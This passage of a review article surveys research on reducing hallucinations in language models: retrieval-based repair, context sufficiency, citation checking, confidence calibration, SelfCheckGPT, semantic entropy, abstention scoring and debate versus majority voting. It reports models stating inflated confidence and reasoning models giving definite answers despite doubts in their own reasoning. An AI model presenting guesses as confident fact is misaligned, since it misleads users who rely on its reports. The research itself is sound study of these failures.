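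The repairs were less reliable than the detection. They fixed 57.6% of the false sentences the system had caught, and introduced errors into 3% of the true ones it had flagged by mistake. At those rates, repairing the articles only after they were finished would have left about a quarter of all sentences false. The further drop to 14.5% presumably came from stopping errors early, since Varshney and colleagues found that a sentence was more likely to be false if it followed a false one.

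Some repairs made a sentence true but irrelevant to the question. When asked about a Harry S. Kennedy, the model called him the 35th president of the United States, and the system changed the name to John F. Kennedy.

They also tested retrieval before the answer in a small comparison. On 50 questions that each required linking two facts, text-davinci-003 was wrong 54% of the time on its own, 38% with search results in the prompt, and 26% when the system checked each step. The last two figures differ by only six questions, and the step-by-step format may account for part of the difference. The topics in the main test came from the longest articles on Wikipedia, so evidence was easier to find than for an obscure subject.

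### When the documents fall short

Zhang and colleagues like outside knowledge because it leaves the model unchanged, and because a company can use it to add internal data or up-to-date information. The studies above support the first point, since they all used finished models. But even without retraining, the method can add a lot of computation to each response. Adding a retrieved paragraph nearly doubled the response time of GPT-J, one of the smaller models that Mallen and colleagues tested, and *RARR* runs a very large model several times for each draft.

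The survey also lists the quality and speed of the retriever and the correcting model as an open problem. The retriever was a weak point in 2022, when Contriever's top paragraph contained the answer to only 42% of PopQA's questions. Later work suggests that a better retriever would solve only part of the problem.

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated the retriever's failures from the model's. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it also says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

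Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, applied this definition and matched human labels on 93% of 115 test cases. On Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, even though each question came with 20.

Large models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did very well when the context was sufficient, though they still made some mistakes, but they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. In an example of their own in the journal version, Zhang and colleagues uploaded several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked Llama 3.1 which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs never mentioned.

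Telling models to refuse whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models were still right 35 to 62% of the time in such cases, and not only on questions they could already answer from memory. A partial clue may be enough for a model that knows the rest. Their method, which considers both the model's confidence and the sufficiency of the context, raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2 to 10%.

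### False pages and conflicting knowledge

A document can be sufficient by this definition and still be wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately allowed this, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare with. Zhang and colleagues call checking web sources an open problem, since a page's content may have been made up by people or written by a language model. The early systems did little about this. *RARR* chooses passages by relevance and *CRITIC* uses the top search result, so both can rely on a false page that ranks highly.

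A false page does more damage when the model relies on it instead of its own knowledge. The survey's discussion of such conflicts focuses on the opposite failure, in which a model ignores a correct document. Context-aware decoding was a remedy for that failure. But Tao and Agrawal's tests showed that misleading documents do more harm to models that follow documents more closely.

Adding more documents may not help either. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Liu and colleagues that models do significantly worse when the evidence they need is in the middle of a long prompt. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on extract length from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens had almost no effect on how many questions had sufficient context.

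### Error rates with search

The survey also lists as an advantage that readers can trace an answer back to its sources. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with newer models. Its benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and each starts a conversation of several turns. Models must cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge then searches the web, opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, and checks whether the cited material supports the claim.

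The best result came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, which still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Fan and colleagues designed the questions to be hard, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. Like the attribution score for *RARR*, the rate is based on whether sources support each claim, so some claims counted as hallucinations may be true.

Even so, a citation is of little use if the source doesn't support the claim, and Fan and colleagues found that this error remained common. Readers who don't open the source will miss it. Even legal experts struggle to spot a model's false statements, according to the survey's journal version, which cites a study of AI legal research tools by Magesh and colleagues. The problem grows in long conversations because early errors lead to later ones, a pattern similar to what Varshney and colleagues saw within a single article.

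## Uncertainty, abstention, self-checking and debate

A model's own uncertainty can help a reader who can't open every source decide which claims to doubt. Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to estimate this uncertainty, using the height of Mount Kilimanjaro (5,895 meters) as their example.

In the example, a model wrongly gives the height as 5,932 meters. Someone who can see the token probabilities might notice that they were low for the digits. Without them, a user might ask the model how confident it is, but here it claims to be 90% confident. Asking the original question three times produces 5,895, 5,932 and 5,921, and this disagreement suggests that the model is guessing.

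According to the survey, each way of estimating uncertainty has a weakness. Companies often withhold token probabilities, models' stated confidence is too high, and it is hard to measure how much differently worded answers agree.

Token probabilities can also be high for a false statement. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it.

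### Asking the model how sure it is

Xiong and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, for answers and confidence scores on eight sets of questions about subjects such as math, law and ethics. Most of the scores were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. To measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, they grouped answers with similar scores and averaged the gap:

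$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(b) - \text{confidence}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. The average gap was 52 percentage points for GPT-3 and 18 for GPT-4.

A model's average confidence can be close to its accuracy even when its confidence scores don't help identify wrong answers. When GPT-4 worked through grade-school math problems step by step, it got 93.6% right and rated its confidence at 100% every time. The gap was only 6.4 points, but the wrong answers had the same score as the right ones.

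Xiong and colleagues therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 averaged 62.7% and GPT-3 51.3%.

With GPT-3.5, sampling five answers to each question and using the share that agreed as the confidence score raised average AUROC from 56.4% to 73.0%. The gain was largest on math, where AUROC rose from 54.8% to 92.7%, while on professional law it reached only 65.6%.

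Larger models still overstate their confidence, though less often, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024).

### Comparing repeated answers

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, extended the comparison of repeated answers to whole passages. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style articles, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Only 27% were accurate. They then sampled 20 more articles on each subject and asked ChatGPT whether each one supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the average of the replies:

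$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

$x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports sentence $i$ and 1 if it doesn't, and $N$ is the number of samples. If 18 of the 20 articles don't support a sentence, it scores 0.9 and is probably false.

Manakul and colleagues evaluated the method by the area under a precision-recall curve, which would be 100 if every false sentence scored higher than every true one. A random ranking would get 73, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. GPT-3's own token probabilities reached 87.5 at best, while SelfCheckGPT reached 93.4 using only text.

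They also tried using token probabilities from LLaMA, to which they had full access, in place of those from GPT-3, the closed model that had written the text. LLaMA's probabilities were a poor substitute, with a correlation of at most 0.36 with human ratings of whole articles, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities and 0.78 for SelfCheckGPT.

The survey reports that combining ways to measure agreement worked best. But Manakul and colleagues call the yes-or-no prompt alone "convincingly the best", and they warn that it takes a lot of computing. Checking an article of eight sentences, about the average length, takes 20 extra articles and 160 yes-or-no questions. Four extra articles worked nearly as well as 20, with a correlation of 0.76.

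SelfCheckGPT only detects errors. The survey also describes work by Mündler and colleagues, who use one model to find contradictions between two responses and another to revise them.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with the problem of wording. When someone asks for the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer, but a measure based on exact wording treats them as different. Their method samples ten answers and has a language model judge whether each implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into the same group, and the method then measures how spread out the groups are:

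$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

$P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ belongs to group $c$. If token probabilities are unavailable, it can be estimated by the share of sampled answers in the group. If all ten answers give the same height for Kilimanjaro, the entropy is 0. If eight give 5,895 meters and two give 5,932, the entropy is about 0.50. If three answers all differ, as in the survey's example, the entropy is 1.10.

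Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, it had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true.

The grouping can still go wrong. One model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" on one try and "1 October 1998" on others. The method counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

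A more serious limit is that semantic entropy can't detect an error the model makes every time. If a model has wrongly learned that Afonso II's mother was Urraca, it may give her name in all ten answers, and the entropy will be 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the correct name, Dulce. SelfCheckGPT has the same limit, so both methods could miss many of the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

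Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the limit and say their method targets confabulations, wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one try to the next. They argue that confabulations make up a large share of errors, because semantic entropy beat methods that can also catch consistent mistakes. But they withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors when given the passages. The result may not carry over to models that have documents to read.

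### Declining to answer

Measuring uncertainty prevents errors only if someone acts on the result. The survey suggests that users filter out or correct uncertain claims. It also describes a check by Luo and colleagues that estimates how familiar a model is with the concepts in a question and stops it from writing about unfamiliar ones. Developers can also add a standing instruction, such as Meta's instruction to Llama 2's chat version not to share false information if it didn't know the answer.

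Otherwise, Zhang and colleagues discuss refusal mainly as a matter of training. Under Schulman's reward scheme, a plain answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $5p - 4$ on average. A hedged answer, which gets +0.5 or −2, earns

$$0.5p - 2(1-p) = 2.5p - 2$$

This is always half the reward for a plain answer:

| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Hedged answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
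| 60% | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.50 | +0.25 | 0 |

A plain answer has the highest expected reward when the model's chance of being correct is above 80%, and "I don't know" has the highest when it is below 80%. Hedging is never the single best choice, even though Zhang and colleagues say the rewards are meant to encourage models to express uncertainty. Reducing the penalty for hedged mistakes from −2 to −1 would fix this by making hedging the best choice between about 67% and 86%.

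Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a refusal earns nothing. Developers who train models to do well on such tests therefore reward them for guessing. Adding a search engine doesn't change this, because when the search fails, guessing still scores better on average than refusing.

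Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. The average score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.8 the penalty is 4, the same as Schulman's for a plain mistake. Because the threshold is in the prompt, one model could be cautious with some questions and bolder with others.

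The proposal works only if models can judge their own confidence, and Kalai and colleagues leave open whether existing models can. They asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some questions call for abstention because nobody could answer them as asked. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who doesn't mention their dog's weight when asking how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. They tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises and some about events after a model's training. Larger Llama models were hardly any better at abstaining than smaller ones.

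Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, s1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24% less on average than comparable models without that training. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize that a problem is unsolvable and still try to answer it.

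This complicates the claim in the survey's third preprint that reasoning models are much better calibrated. A model may have well-calibrated confidence on ordinary questions and still answer one that lacks essential information. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, so part of the problem can be fixed without retraining.

### Checking a draft from memory

A model can also check its own draft for mistakes. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a request for politicians born in New York City. ChatGPT's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The model then writes a question to check each name, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and answers it from memory. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.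 It then writes a new list that keeps Trump and drops the other two.

This can work because models tend to answer short, separate questions more accurately than they state the same facts in a long response. But a model is likely to repeat the draft's mistakes if the draft is in the prompt while it answers. Dhuliawala and colleagues therefore put the checking questions in a new prompt without the draft, or give each question its own prompt. They include the draft again only when the model compares it with the answers and writes the final version.

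They tested the method on LLaMA-65B with 56 questions that asked for people of a certain profession born in a certain city. The average draft had 0.59 correct names and 2.95 wrong ones. After the model checked its draft in a separate prompt, the average list had 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong ones. The share of correct names rose from 17% to 36%, but the lists lost more than a third of their correct names.

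Most of that improvement came without hiding the draft. When the model wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt with the draft in view, 29% of the names were correct. When each question had its own prompt, 32% were correct, slightly fewer than when the model answered them together in one new prompt.

The method can also add correct information. On 418 questions that each had several short answers, the model found 46% of the correct answers, up from 38%, and 50% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 40%.

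A model that checks its answers from memory can't correct a fact it has learned wrongly. If asked separately about Afonso II's mother, it may name Urraca again. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data.

Huang and colleagues made a similar objection in their 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. The retrieval experiments partly support it, since both *CRITIC* and Varshney and colleagues' system performed much worse from memory than with a search engine. Still, those results and the gains from Chain-of-Verification show that a model can catch some of its own mistakes without outside help.

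### Cross-examination and debate

Another method, from Cohen and colleagues in 2023, uses a second model to question the first repeatedly about a claim it has made and check its replies for contradictions. According to Dhuliawala and colleagues, this can detect wrong answers better than confidence scores do.

In a debate, several models, or several copies of one, answer the same question independently. They read one another's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds, until they settle on a single response. In the survey's example, a model names *Chicago* as Broadway's fourth-longest-running show, others object, and the final answer is *Wicked*. The survey credits Du and colleagues with pioneering the method in 2023. They tested it on biographies of computer scientists and found that debate produced fewer false statements than a single model did.

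A debate uses far more computing than a single answer, so part of its advantage may come from the extra tries. An obvious alternative is to sample the same number of answers independently and take the most common one. *Debate or Vote* (2025) concludes that such majority voting accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. On seven benchmarks, voting alone raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, from 72.1% to 76.9%.

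*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares the two methods with a similar amount of generated text, again using small models. Three models debating for three rounds beat a single answer by 3.3 points on grade-school math and 6.6 points on MMLU, the broad exam, but had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as voting, because each model had to process the others' arguments in each round.

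Debate can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debating teams with models that revised their answers alone. The debates used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens, and their accuracy was the same or lower. In the worst cases, models adopted the majority's answer 85.5% of the time, and the final vote often discarded a correct answer that one of them had given.

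These results don't rule out debate as a useful method. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to teams of identical small models with no assigned roles. Models in such a team can learn little from one another if they all make the same mistakes, and *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that debating models often gave similar answers despite efforts to make them differ. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) notes that Du and colleagues found debate helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways.

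Mixed teams are one way to get that diversity. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the wrong majorities from the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Across the experiments, debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, so the exchange of arguments appears to have some effect. However, voting over independent answers improved accuracy at least as much for the same budget.

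Debate has beaten voting with the same number of model calls in at least one case. *MADIAVE* (2025) had GPT-4o infer attributes that were only implied in the material it was given. Two models debating for five rounds, or ten calls, got 87.9% right, compared with 86.7% for a majority vote over ten calls and 85.7% for a single answer. The gain over voting was small and came from a narrow task. Adding more debaters within the ten-call limit didn't help.

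Voting also needs answers that a program can match and count, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. There is no simple way to take a majority vote on a whole biography, the kind of text in Du and colleagues' original test, so debate may be more useful there. But repeated sampling can be adapted to long text. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies into claims, wrote questions about each one and compared several answers. This method identified false claims better than asking the model directly whether they were true.
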